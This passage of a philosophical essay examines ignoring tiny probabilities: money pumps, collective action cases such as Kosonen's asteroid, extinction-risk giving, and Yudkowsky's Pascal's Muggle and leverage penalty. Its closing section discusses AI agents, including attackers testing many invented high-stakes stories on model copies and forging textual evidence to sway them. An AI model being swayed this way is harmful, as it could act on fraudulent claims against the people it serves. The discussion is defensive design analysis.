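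- **Avoiding exploitable plans** means never paying for something one could keep for free. The agent escapes the original scheme but not a version with three options. It starts with A and can buy B for a quarter of a cent, with a chance to cancel the toss later, or for half a cent without that chance. It pays half a cent, because it knows it would cancel. It did not have B to begin with, so it has not broken its rule, but it has paid twice as much as it needed to.
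- **Avoiding dominated plans** means never paying more for a plan that one could have for less. The agent now keeps A in the version with three options. Yet by its own ranking A is worse than the plan it has ruled out, so it is hard to see the reason for the policy. The exploiter can also change the odds of the ticket he is selling very slightly, so that it is no longer the same as B with a fee. The policy then does not apply, and the agent pays.

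One variant of probability discounting avoids the loss without any such policy, but only from some starting points. It measures gains and losses relative to what the agent already has. If the agent has B, swapping it for A counts as a 1 per cent chance of saving $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The agent ignores both chances and breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which favours A, so it no longer has any reason to pay. The problem returns if someone offers B to an agent that does not already have it.

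### Do money pumps show irrationality?

Someone who ignores small probabilities might say that the agent in the pump did nothing wrong. It knew that it would cancel the toss, so refusing both offers was not a real option, and it chose the better of the two plans it could carry out. Kosonen replies that the argument is against the agent's preferences as a whole. The best plan was unavailable only because of those preferences, so its unavailability does not defend them.

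Philosophers disagree about money pumps in general. Levi (2022) argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* that they fail to prove that rational preferences must be free of cycles. Another objection is that backward induction requires the agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) agree that this assumption is implausible, and avoid it by using problems in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the decision problem. Their target is cyclic preferences, but the two-ticket pump seems to have the same feature, because the agent has nothing more to decide after either paying the half cent or cancelling the toss.

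A given pump also works only on some agents. According to the abstract of Gustafsson's *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, the standard pump for cyclic preferences works on agents who do not look ahead, while another version works only on those who do. Kosonen's pump and its reversed form divide agents in the same way. In practice an exploiter would need to know the agent's threshold and how it plans, so actual losses might be rare. This matters little if the pump is meant to reveal a fault in the preferences, but more to someone who only wants a rule that works well in ordinary life.

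Kosonen says in her 2024 paper that much of her discussion of independence also applies to other views that violate it. But in her thesis she argues that some of those views have a better defence, because a person may reject independence for other reasons and use resolute choice to avoid being exploited, without having to go through with anything as bad as the coin toss.

She thinks the agent's preference for B over A, however large the loss, is bad enough in itself, even if losing money in this way is no sign of irrationality. This seems the better ground for her objection, since it does not depend on backward induction or a clever exploiter. She notes that agents with unbounded utilities face money pumps too, because they violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many outcomes. A fanatic who uses the pump to argue against someone with a threshold therefore has a similar problem.

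### Many agents with small chances

The button case has a counterpart in which different people make the choices. In Kosonen's "Asteroid", an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost of firing. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold ignores the chance that their own system will make the difference and considers only the cost, so if all the operators reason this way, nobody fires.

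Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas. Each person does what is best according to a theory, but together they do worse by the same theory's standard. The operators here may all be impartial altruists with exactly the same aim, whereas the trouble in a Prisoner's Dilemma comes from people having different aims.

The asteroid example is a problem for agents that ignore improbable states, such as the state in which one particular system makes the difference. Agents that ignore improbable outcomes have a similar problem when there are many asteroids and each system can aim at only one. Each asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth, though one of them probably will, so every operator ignores the asteroid assigned to them.

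People often defend voting by saying that a single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election but would affect millions of people if it did. An agent that ignores such small chances can't defend voting this way, or any other joint effort in which one contribution will almost certainly make no difference.

Celebratory gunfire involves harm instead of help. In the version discussed earlier, one shot over a crowd puts each bystander at negligible risk but will probably hit somebody, so the shooter should add up the risks to all the bystanders. This is not always enough. Suppose 10,000 people in different places each fire one shot, and each shot has a 1-in-20,000 chance of hitting anyone. The total risk from each shot is negligible by Buffon's standard, yet the chance that somebody gets hit is about 39 per cent. To avoid this result, the shooters would have to consider one another's shots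 as well.

### What people can achieve together

Kosonen proposes that agents in such cases should consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She calls this principle Collective Difference-Making. One way to follow it is to set the threshold so low that these dilemmas do not arise. Another is to reason as if a single agent faced everybody's choices one after another, which extends Smith and Monton's reply from one life to many.

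The principle need not force anyone to pay the mugger. Even if a googolplex of people all receive his offer, the chance that any of them gets the reward is still tiny, because every offer depends on the same fact, whether he has magical powers. The operators' chances, by contrast, add up because they are independent.

Kosonen describes several reasons for accepting the principle:

- Groups may have reasons to act, just as individuals do, and each member may then have a reason to do their part.
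- A person may help to cause a result without making the difference to it. On Julia Nefsky's account, this can happen when it is still uncertain whether the result will come about and whether enough people will contribute.
- Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and a rule of firing at asteroids presumably qualifies.
- Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. If an operator's decision to fire makes it likely that many others will fire too, the chance of success given that decision is no longer negligible.

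Each of these reasons has difficulties. A reader of an online summary of Kosonen's paper objects that someone who judges options only by the welfare they produce has no reason to care about a collective probability. Nobody can choose what everyone else does, so the collective probability is not a feature of any option a person has. The same reader doubts that evidential decision theory makes enough difference, unless the agent's choices are correlated with those of many others across a very large multiverse. The first objection is a strong reason not to judge one's own act by what the group could achieve, but it does not solve the operators' problem. An operator who considers only their own options and ignores small probabilities will still not fire.

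One problem with the principle is that it requires deciding who counts as an agent, and Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI do. The principle also conflicts with separability, the idea that matters the agent cannot affect should not change which option is better. It implies that an operator should fire if thousands of others face the same choice, but not if there are no others, even though the operator's own system works equally well either way.

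Leaving out distant agents restores some separability, but it can create a dilemma involving the agents left out. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system that is very unlikely to work. If everyone considers only their own planet, nobody fires and every planet is lost, whereas at least one would probably survive if everyone fired. But if agents take account of everybody in a very large universe, they may hardly ever find a probability small enough to ignore.

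It may also be impossible to know how many others face similar choices. Kosonen points out a strange consequence. Suppose there is a tiny probability that countless agents face choices involving tiny probabilities. The agent can ignore this possibility or take it seriously, and either attitude supports itself. If the agent ignores it, the agent will treat the number of such agents as small, which makes it right to ignore the possibility. If the agent takes it seriously, the agent will treat the number as very large, which makes it right to take the possibility seriously.

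### Extinction risk

These questions have a practical bearing on longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions, the value of an act depends mainly on its effects in the far future. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine this view, although it seems to offer a quick answer to it.

She rejects the argument that extinction itself is too unlikely to count. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, far above any proposed threshold, though this includes disasters that people survive, so the chance of extinction is lower. One can describe any disaster so narrowly that its probability becomes negligible, for example by naming the day an asteroid hits, but the choice of description is arbitrary. Tail discounting does not exclude extinction either, provided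 that there is a reasonable chance of both worse and better outcomes.

Another argument is that the future looks much smaller once one ignores unlikely possibilities such as settling space. Kosonen tests this with a donor whose $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if spent on bednets. Using estimates from around 2021, she calculates how much the same gift could lower the risk of extinction over the next century, and how long humanity would have to last for that to do more good than the bednets. She assumes a population of 11 billion and 80-year lives. The table also gives the effect, implied by her figures, of the whole programme the donor would contribute to.

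| Cause | Risk reduction from $10,000 | Risk reduction from the whole programme | Expected lifespan of humanity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | About 1 in 300 billion ($1.2 billion) | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | About 1 in 2.2 million ($250 billion) | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion) | 265 years |

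The case for AI safety does not depend on space settlement, because the required lifespan is short. It would hold even if the yearly risk of extinction were as high as 0.38 per cent, or roughly one in three over a century.

The most serious argument is that the donor's own chance of making a difference is negligible. Under Buffon's threshold, all three gifts are too unlikely to help, so the donor would buy the bednets. Under Monton's, only the gift to asteroid detection is too unlikely to help. Kosonen's reply depends on whether people should consider what they can achieve together. If they should, the relevant probability is that of the whole programme, which is not negligible. If they should not, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters such as the asteroid, so the rule is implausible anyway.

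Whether the whole programme's effect is negligible still depends on the threshold. On these figures, all three programmes are well above Monton's threshold, but none is above Buffon's. Kosonen calls the figure for AI conservative, because it assumes a 0.1 per cent risk this century. The median expert in the survey she cites gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at some point. If that were the risk, a billion dollars that removed a hundredth of it would lower the probability by 1 in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold.

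The other half of her answer is less secure. A person might admit that ignoring small probabilities sometimes leads groups to disaster and still think this better than letting tiny probabilities determine their choices. That person could consistently buy the bednets. But they would have to accept that if every donor reasoned this way, nobody would fund work that might well have prevented a catastrophe. Kosonen also allows that people may be unable to noticeably affect some existential risks even together, and that the argument for ignoring those risks still stands.

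## Can strong evidence overcome a leverage penalty?

An agent that ignores small probabilities can still recognise when new evidence makes an unlikely outcome likely. But a leverage penalty can make a claim so improbable that no later evidence could make it likely. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2013, in the same essay in which he defends the penalty, and called an agent that has it a "Pascal's Muggle", after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

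### A mugger who offers proof

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs the world as a computer simulation, and offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent refuses because it puts the probability of having so much influence at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky. People in the next street scream, so others see it too. An image of the mugger appears through the gap, at a console with a green button that will save the lives. The agent now accepts that he may be a Matrix Lord but is still certain that he is lying about the googolplex people.

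The arithmetic supports the agent. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Each bit of evidence doubles the ratio, so the number of bits needed to reach even odds depends on the prior:

| Prior probability | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 20 bits |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 60 bits |
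| 1 in 10⁶⁸ | 226 bits |
| 1 in a googol | 332 bits |
| 1 in a googolplex | About 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

Yudkowsky estimates that a person's eyes supply the brain with about a million bits per second after early processing. That is about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century, far less than a googol. The agent could also be hallucinating. The chance that its neurons rearranged themselves by accident to produce the torn sky is tiny, but far greater than one in a googolplex. Therefore, no experience can be a googolplex times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is not. Even if he moved the planets and observatories confirmed it, the agent would have to keep disbelieving him.

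One reader objected that probability theory sets no such limit. An agent could give the torn sky itself a prior of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and then seeing it might be convincing. This is formally correct, but the agent would also have to treat every trick or hallucination that looks like a torn sky as equally improbable, and tricks and hallucinations are much more likely than that.

Another reader gave an example in which this kind of disbelief is reasonable. A planet of 3↑↑↑3 people holds a lottery, and a small fraction of them dress up as lottery officials to steal people's identity cards. The same reasoning works with smaller numbers. If the planet has 10 billion people and one in a million gets a visit from a fake official, there are 10,000 fake visits and one real one. The winner should therefore distrust the official at her door, even though she will lose her prize by doing so. With a larger population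 and the same rate of fraud, an official at the door would be even less likely to be real. He could convince her only with evidence that impostors could almost never fake.

### A theory that implies too many people

In the next part of Yudkowsky's story, a colleague at the agent's physics institute has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that if the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computation and create around a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive now would be able to affect all of them. The agent concludes that the equations must be wrong.

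The colleague suggests that her actions might have almost no effect on whether that future happens. The agent replies that only about a hundred billion people have lived, so her share of the influence could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion still leaves a number far too large for the agent to accept.

The agent's disbelief is harder to defend here than in the mugger case. The colleague has no motive to lie, and the agent finds no fault with her data or mathematics. It rejects the equations because of what people might one day do with them, but would accept equally well-supported equations that had no such use.

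### Penalties that ordinary experience can overcome

A leverage penalty does not cause this trouble at every scale. Yudkowsky considers a future the size of the known universe, with room for roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and what they do may determine whether the rest of that life exists. In his version of Hanson's counting argument, ten decisions can settle each fate, so the prior probability of being in their position is about 10 × 10¹¹/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

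As the table shows, 226 bits of evidence offset this penalty. The eyes deliver that many bits in under a millisecond, although much of the information is repetitive. If no one but early humans has experiences like those of a person on Earth today, a person can establish that they are an early human by looking around a room.

Someone might also doubt that they are special among early humans. Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. Being one of them is ten million times less likely than being an early human, but this adds only 23 bits to the 226. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that anyone too modest to believe they could be one of the 10,000 should find it much harder to believe that they live on Earth so early.

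These calculations assume that people's experiences are what they seem to be. If future civilisations run 10²⁰ simulations of early human life for every real one, a person looking around a room is probably in a simulation and has much less influence than they seem to have. Yudkowsky says the person's influence might still be large, and that the penalty does not require anyone to believe in the simulations.

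He also criticises people who accept a one-in-a-million prior of doing something important and then dismiss all their evidence because deluded people think they have evidence too. They become as unable to learn as the agent in the alley, even though no googolplex is involved. This criticism is fair when the evidence is something deluded people usually lack, such as a result that others have checked, but less persuasive when the only evidence is a strong feeling of importance.

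Evidence can overcome a leverage penalty only if the agent's experiences are at least as rare, in the universe it believes in, as its leverage. Early humans can meet this requirement in a universe of 10⁸⁰ lives, but nobody can in a universe of 3↑↑↑3. With that many people, a vast number would have any given experience by accident. Some would be Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form through random movements of matter and have false memories. Almost everyone whose experiences suggested they could save 3↑↑↑3 people would be mistaken.

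### Paying in proportion to the evidence

An agent can act on evidence without being convinced by it. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, and the agent gives this a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Then the sky tears open, which the agent would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance before today. Yudkowsky therefore takes the likelihood ratio to be at least a billion to one. A ratio of a billion to one raises the probability to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, so the expected benefit is a billion lives. The agent hands over the five dollars even though it still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying.

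The number he promises makes no difference once it is well above a billion:

| Lives promised | Prior probability | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 1 | About 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| A googol | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10⁹¹ | 1 billion |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1 in 3↑↑↑3 | 1 billion in 3↑↑↑3 | 1 billion |

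Someone who applies the penalty can therefore be swayed by better evidence from the mugger but not by exaggeration, which is roughly how a sensible person would want to respond.

The calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, a billion-to-one likelihood ratio leaves an expected benefit of about 10⁻²¹ of a life. The agent would need about 130 bits of evidence to bring the expected benefit back to a billion lives. Seeing the sky torn open repeatedly might not provide that much evidence, because a Matrix Lord who was lying about the lives could do it as often as an honest one.

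Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious". He prefers it to ignoring the torn sky, because the agent at least reacts to what it sees. But he is uneasy about an agent that hands over money while claiming the chance that the money will do any good is a billion in 3↑↑↑3. He thinks he would stop believing the original probability if he were in the same position.

The uneasiness seems justified, because the agent acts sensibly only when the stakes are large enough to cancel the penalty. At the physics institute, it would care a great deal about protecting the googolplex descendants, but it would refuse to spend a dollar on an instrument that works only if the colleague's equations are correct. The instrument's payoff is ordinary, and the agent still gives the equations a probability of about one in a googolplex.

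### Revising the prior after a surprise

Yudkowsky's alternative is to treat the torn sky as a sign that the prior was wrong. If an agent gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence favouring it by ten billion to one, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. But an agent with accurate priors would almost never see evidence that strong for a false claim it had thought of in advance, so Yudkowsky thinks the agent should also ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was a mistake. He would pay the mugger the five dollars and listen carefully to what the mugger said about probability.

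The mugger has a good answer to this. He asks whether Yudkowsky would take the offer seriously if he saw the torn sky, and Yudkowsky agrees that he would. But no evidence a person could receive in a lifetime has a likelihood ratio above about 10 to the power 10²⁶, and even that limit is extremely generous. If such evidence would make the claim credible, the claim's probability must already be at least about 1 in 10 to the power 10²⁶. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that probability is easily enough to justify paying now, without having seen the torn sky.

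Yudkowsky refuses anyway and admits that he is being incoherent. He defends this by saying that he has limited computing power, and he compares the case to mathematics. Someone who accepts a set of axioms might give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true because they cannot see whether it follows. When a friend shows them a lemma that makes the theorem obvious, they give the theorem and the lemma together a 90 per cent chance. These answers conflict, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts, but only because the person had not worked out everything the axioms implied. The sensible response is to raise the original 50 per cent.

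He makes a similar reply to the complaint that nobody could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. People are fallible, but they cannot use that fact to raise the probability of every strange claim, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. He would reconsider a tiny prior only when strong evidence arrives, not when someone merely imagines it.

An agent could coherently revise its prior if it had always allowed some chance that the leverage penalty was wrong. The torn sky would then raise that chance in the usual way. But as Kaas pointed out, that doubt is enough for the original mugging to succeed. Yudkowsky's agent has to leave the possibility out of its calculations until something shocking happens, and he concedes that he has not fully specified when or how the agent should then reconsider it.

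### Two replies from 2017

In December 2017, the LessWrong writers Alex Mennen and Zvi Mowshowitz each replied to Yudkowsky. Both denied that the leverage penalty explains why people refuse to pay, but they drew very different conclusions.

Mennen argued that people do not assign probabilities as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Suppose that after tearing open the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unrelated and surprising claim is also true. A third party later offers a bet on that claim. Most people would think they had learned something about it and might bet on it if the odds were good enough. An agent with the leverage penalty would think it had learned nothing, because the mugger vouched for the claim only if his story is true, and the agent still gives that story a probability of almost zero.

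Mennen also rejected the defence from limited computing power. The person in the mathematical example changes their answer as soon as they think of the lemma, without observing anything new. Similarly, someone who has thought about the torn sky can work out what they would believe if they saw it. Mennen suggested that they might give such a display a probability of 10⁻¹² and judge that, if they saw it, the mugger's claim would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being true. The claim then has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ even before they see the display.

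This follows because a coherent agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If that probability is p, the chance of it ever reaching q is at most p/q. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3 can therefore have at most a 1,000-in-3↑↑↑3 chance of ever thinking it 1-in-1,000 likely. Mennen proposed, for this reason, that no claim about the world should get a probability below about 1 in 10 to the power 10²⁶, the lowest that a lifetime of evidence could overturn.

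Mennen's point about imagined evidence seems right. If Yudkowsky can predict that he would abandon the prior on seeing the sky open, he has no good reason to wait for that to happen before abandoning it. But an agent that accepts this point and still values lives in proportion to their number must pay the mugger. Mennen avoids this by bounding utility, and he thinks bounded utility is the real reason people refuse to pay. He supported this with a choice that involves no tiny probabilities. One option guarantees a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people, and the other gives a 10 per cent chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of happy lives, but he thought almost everyone would turn it down.

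In another argument, he imagined 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, only one of whom meets a mugger. If that copy refuses to pay, the mugger kills all the others. An agent that chooses one policy for all its copies can save them whichever copy it happens to be, so the leverage penalty does not apply. Readers objected that he had left out a more likely world with just as many copies and no Matrix Lords, in which ordinary swindlers approach a small fraction of the copies. In that world, a policy of paying would cost an enormous number of copies five dollars each.

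Mennen accepted this in a follow-up post, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. But we can also imagine a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 of them meet real Matrix Lords, then an equally large world with only swindlers, and so on. The verdict changes with each addition and never settles, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. He concluded that an agent that values lives in proportion to their number has no coherent reason to pay or to refuse, unless something limits the total value in the world.

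Mowshowitz said that he would refuse at first and pay after seeing the mugger tear open the sky, although he thought the mugger was probably not a Matrix Lord in either case. He agreed that the probability that he was one was always far higher than five in a googolplex. The torn sky changes the incentive that paying creates. A person who pays for a story alone gives every liar a reason to tell one, just as robbers would carry bananas if people handed their wallets to anyone holding one. A mugger who can tear open the sky has gone to more trouble than five dollars is worth, so paying him does not encourage swindlers.

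This is a good reason not to pay more when someone merely names a larger number. But a commenter under the post objected that it doesn't solve the whole problem, because encouraging swindlers does only ordinary harm, and without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people outweighs that harm. Mowshowitz replied that his choice is linked to those of similar agents in other worlds, including the ones the mugger might save, so a bad policy could do enormous harm too. He gave no calculation showing that this harm would always outweigh the chance of saving those people. He also relied on some of the inconsistency that Yudkowsky allows himself.

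### Early humans and the size of the future

Philosophers have since examined a milder version of the leverage penalty in debating whether people alive today are unusually influential. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures a time's influence by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. He doubts that the present is the most influential time in a vast future.

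He explains his prior in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, an online exchange. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent should reason as if it were a random member of whatever population exists, so in a population of n, its prior probability of being among the m most influential members is m/n. With a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 10¹⁸.

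Reaching even odds from that prior takes only 60 bits of evidence, far fewer than the 226 in Yudkowsky's example, but MacAskill still thinks it would be hard for the available arguments to overcome it. He says that a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance supports its hypothesis by a factor of about 3, and that people regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Much stronger evidence is not rare, since reading a winning lottery number in a newspaper provides it, but strong evidence about influence is harder to find. Looking around a room shows people that they live in the twenty-first century, but not that people in this century have unusual power over the future.

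Evidence of being on Earth does not show that the future will be large. Yudkowsky's calculation compares early humans with everyone else in a universe of 10⁸⁰ lives. Suppose the agent also considers that humanity might die out soon, after 10¹¹ lives. In that case, every human is an early human. If there are 10⁸⁰ lives in total, a randomly chosen one has about a 1-in-10⁶⁹ chance of being early. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding oneself among the early humans therefore favours early extinction by a factor of 10⁶⁹, and further evidence of being on Earth does not reverse this. Yudkowsky said he worried that his prior might have crazy implications for problems of this kind.

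This is a form of the doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) examines a later version, on which we should become more confident that humanity will not last much longer because it is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. He argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original. One can still resist the conclusion by becoming less confident that people today can affect humanity's survival.

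The agent at the physics institute could give either response. The counting argument limits how many people can have power over others who actually exist, and the equations imply only that a googolplex people could exist. The agent could accept the equations and conclude that humanity will almost certainly die out before creating those people, or that nothing done today affects whether it will. This is better than rejecting good physics, but the agent would still draw an extremely confident conclusion about humanity's future from a count of possible people.

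The penalty also depends on how an agent handles uncertainty about population size. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, points out that people who think this century is critical usually think so because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's prior assumes a future of trillions of trillions of people. Someone unsure of the future population N should average 1/N over the possibilities rather than divide 1 by the average N, and small values of N matter most to that average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in 10¹⁸. But most of this probability comes from cases where few people remain to be influenced, so it does not make power over a vast population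 any more likely.

Some philosophers prefer the self-indication assumption to self-sampling. It treats an agent's own existence as evidence for a larger population, in proportion to its size, and it can remove the leverage penalty altogether. Suppose two worlds are equally likely at the outset. One has 1,000 people, one of whom meets a fraudulent mugger. The other has a million people, one of whom meets an honest mugger with power over all the rest. Under self-sampling, a person who meets a mugger should think the odds are 1,000 to 1 against his being honest. Under self-indication, the person's existence makes the larger world 1,000 times more likely, which cancels the penalty and makes the odds even.

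The odds that the mugger is honest get worse again if the larger world has frauds too. If one person in 1,000 there meets a fraud, that world contains 1,000 frauds and one honest mugger, and under self-indication the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the mugger being honest. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, by Mennen, explains that self-indication requires the agent to compare the expected number of people who meet honest muggers with the expected number who meet any mugger. He thinks an agent that values lives in proportion to their number should reason this way. But if the expected population is infinite, both numbers can be infinite, and the agent then has no definite probability for the evidence to change.

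## How the rules would work inside an AI agent

Yudkowsky took up the problem because a program that calculates expected utilities has no instinct to dismiss the mugger. He wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that someone will eventually have to build a prior into a self-improving AI. His best candidate was the combined leverage and complexity penalty, but he still called the problem "wide-open".

Most of today's AI agents run on language models, which do not calculate expected utilities from an explicit prior. A developer can train or instruct a model to follow a rule, or write a separate program that checks the model's plans. The choice of rule matters more for agents than for chatbots. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that an agent acts on its own, whereas a chatbot mainly gives people information, so most of its effects depend on what people decide.

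### Three demands

A rule for an AI agent should let it resist people who invent claims about enormous stakes and still notice real dangers of catastrophe. It should also prevent harm from small risks that many copies of the agent take at once.

An AI agent is an easier target for invented claims than a person, because an attacker can try thousands of stories on copies of the same model and keep the one that works best. A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold protects the agent only from stories it finds less probable than that. An attacker with a slightly more believable story can still promise a prize of any size.

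Under a leverage penalty, someone making a threat or promise gains nothing by claiming that it affects more people, so he has to supply evidence. But much of an AI agent's evidence is text, which is easy to forge. If forgers could produce an equally convincing laboratory report one time in ten, the report raises the odds of the claim by at most a factor of ten. The agent therefore needs to know how often people forge such reports. Stakes-sensitive scepticism starts from this kind of knowledge, so it seems the most natural defence. However, it stops every possible claim only if the agent's probabilities keep falling faster than the stakes rise.

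A threshold can make an agent neglect a real risk of catastrophe if the agent makes decisions often. Suppose an agent runs a dam that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing this year, and a cheap repair would remove the danger. If the agent reconsiders the repair every hour, the chance of failure before its next decision is about 1 in 9 million. If it reconsiders every second, the chance is about 1 in 30 billion. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, it would put off the repair every time, but if it decided once a year, it would order the repair at once. A threshold for an agent that decides this often therefore has to specify the period over which the probability is measured.

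The leverage penalty causes little trouble at this scale. On Yudkowsky's version of the counting argument, the prior probability of being responsible for the fate of 8 billion people is at most 1 in 80 million, which about 26 bits of evidence would offset. The effect of stakes-sensitive scepticism depends largely on what the agent has learned to doubt. It should trust its own pressure gauges more than a stranger who says the dam is about to burst. An agent that had learned only to distrust large numbers might ignore both the gauges and the stranger's warning.

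The demand about copies resembles the asteroid case, in which every operator ignores their own small chance of success. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, and each takes a shortcut that has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Each copy ignores the danger if it uses Buffon's threshold, yet the company should expect about 20 accidents. One can object that nobody chooses for everyone when the agents are people, but the developer does choose for every copy and can apply the threshold to the whole policy. If the accidents are independent, at least one is almost certain, so the developer will take the danger into account.

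However, copies of one model also share its flaws. Suppose the shortcut is harmless unless the model has a defect, which has a 1-in-50,000 chance of existing. If the defect exists, every copy causes an accident. The expected number of accidents is still 20, but the chance of any accident is now only 1 in 50,000, so a developer with Buffon's threshold ignores the possibility of a million accidents at once. Adding up the risks across copies does not help, because they all depend on the same defect. An agent that uses either of the other two rules still maximises expected utility, so it counts the 20 accidents in both cases.

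### What a designer must fix in advance

The designer has to choose the threshold. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI agent ignore any hypothesis less probable than a complete failure of its own reasoning or perception. He argues that the agent could never have good reason to believe such a hypothesis, because a failure would always explain the evidence for it better. He suggests that the chance of such a failure might be 1 in 10¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

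This is one author's unreviewed proposal, and its main argument seems mistaken. If an agent watches forty coin flips, the sequence it sees had a prior probability of about 1 in a trillion, but the agent should still believe what it saw. A malfunction could have shown it any of a trillion sequences, so it is a poor explanation for this one. The proposal also sets the highest thresholds for the least reliable agents, so an agent whose reasoning fails one time in 1,000 would ignore a 1-in-2,000 chance of an explosion.

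Razdan responds to the worry about grave dangers by arguing that most of them are far more probable than a realistic failure rate, and that separate safety analyses can use other thresholds. He adds that a committee of independent agents could safely use a lower threshold, because most of its members would rarely fail together. Copies of one model would not be independent.

The designer must also specify which outcomes count as the same, since any outcome becomes improbable if it is described in enough detail. This problem arises for a program that plans by simulating possible futures, because each complete simulated future is extremely improbable. Such a program may also ignore small probabilities even if nobody designed it to. If it samples 1,000 futures, it has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including an event with a probability of one in a million. If the event does appear, the program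 treats it as a 1-in-1,000 chance, a thousand times too high.

Some versions of probability discounting measure gains and losses from a baseline, usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. For a machine that runs all the time, "doing nothing" could mean carrying on as before or switching off. Suppose an agent runs the pumps that keep a town dry. Its present plan has a 1-in-20,000 chance of letting the town flood, and an easy precaution would remove that risk.

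- If the baseline is the present plan, the precaution offers a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving the town. The agent ignores this under Buffon's threshold and sees only the cost.
- If the baseline is switching the pumps off, which would certainly flood the town, the precaution raises the chance of saving the town from 99.995 per cent to 100 per cent. Both figures are far above the threshold, so the agent counts the difference and takes the precaution.

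A leverage penalty can be applied to a single copy of a model or to the model as a whole. Suppose that each of a million copies can affect 1,000 people, so that together they can affect a billion. The penalty is then about 1 in 1,000 for one copy and about 1 in a billion for the whole model. Ordinary evidence can overcome either penalty, but the designer must use the same unit for the penalty and for the number of people affected. An agent that counted all billion people but applied the penalty for one copy would give an unsupported claim an expected value of a million lives instead of one.

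Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill on paying AIs to cooperate, raises a similar question about whether an AI is a single running copy or the model that all the copies share. If each copy cares equally about payments to the others, paying one is enough, but if copies care only about themselves, each must be paid. The essay recommends paying every copy, which works in both cases and costs little. A designer who wants a leverage penalty has no similarly easy way to avoid choosing between the copy and the model.

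### An agent that is unsure what to value

An agent may be unsure about what matters as well as about the facts, and give some credence to several moral theories. The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent scores each action under each theory, multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, and chooses the action with the highest total.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a firefighting robot. The robot can go into a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or break into a room on the left, where there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped. It has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory, on which it should choose the left room because it would save two people there on average, and 1 per cent credence in a theory on which it has an almost absolute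 duty to save the person it can see.

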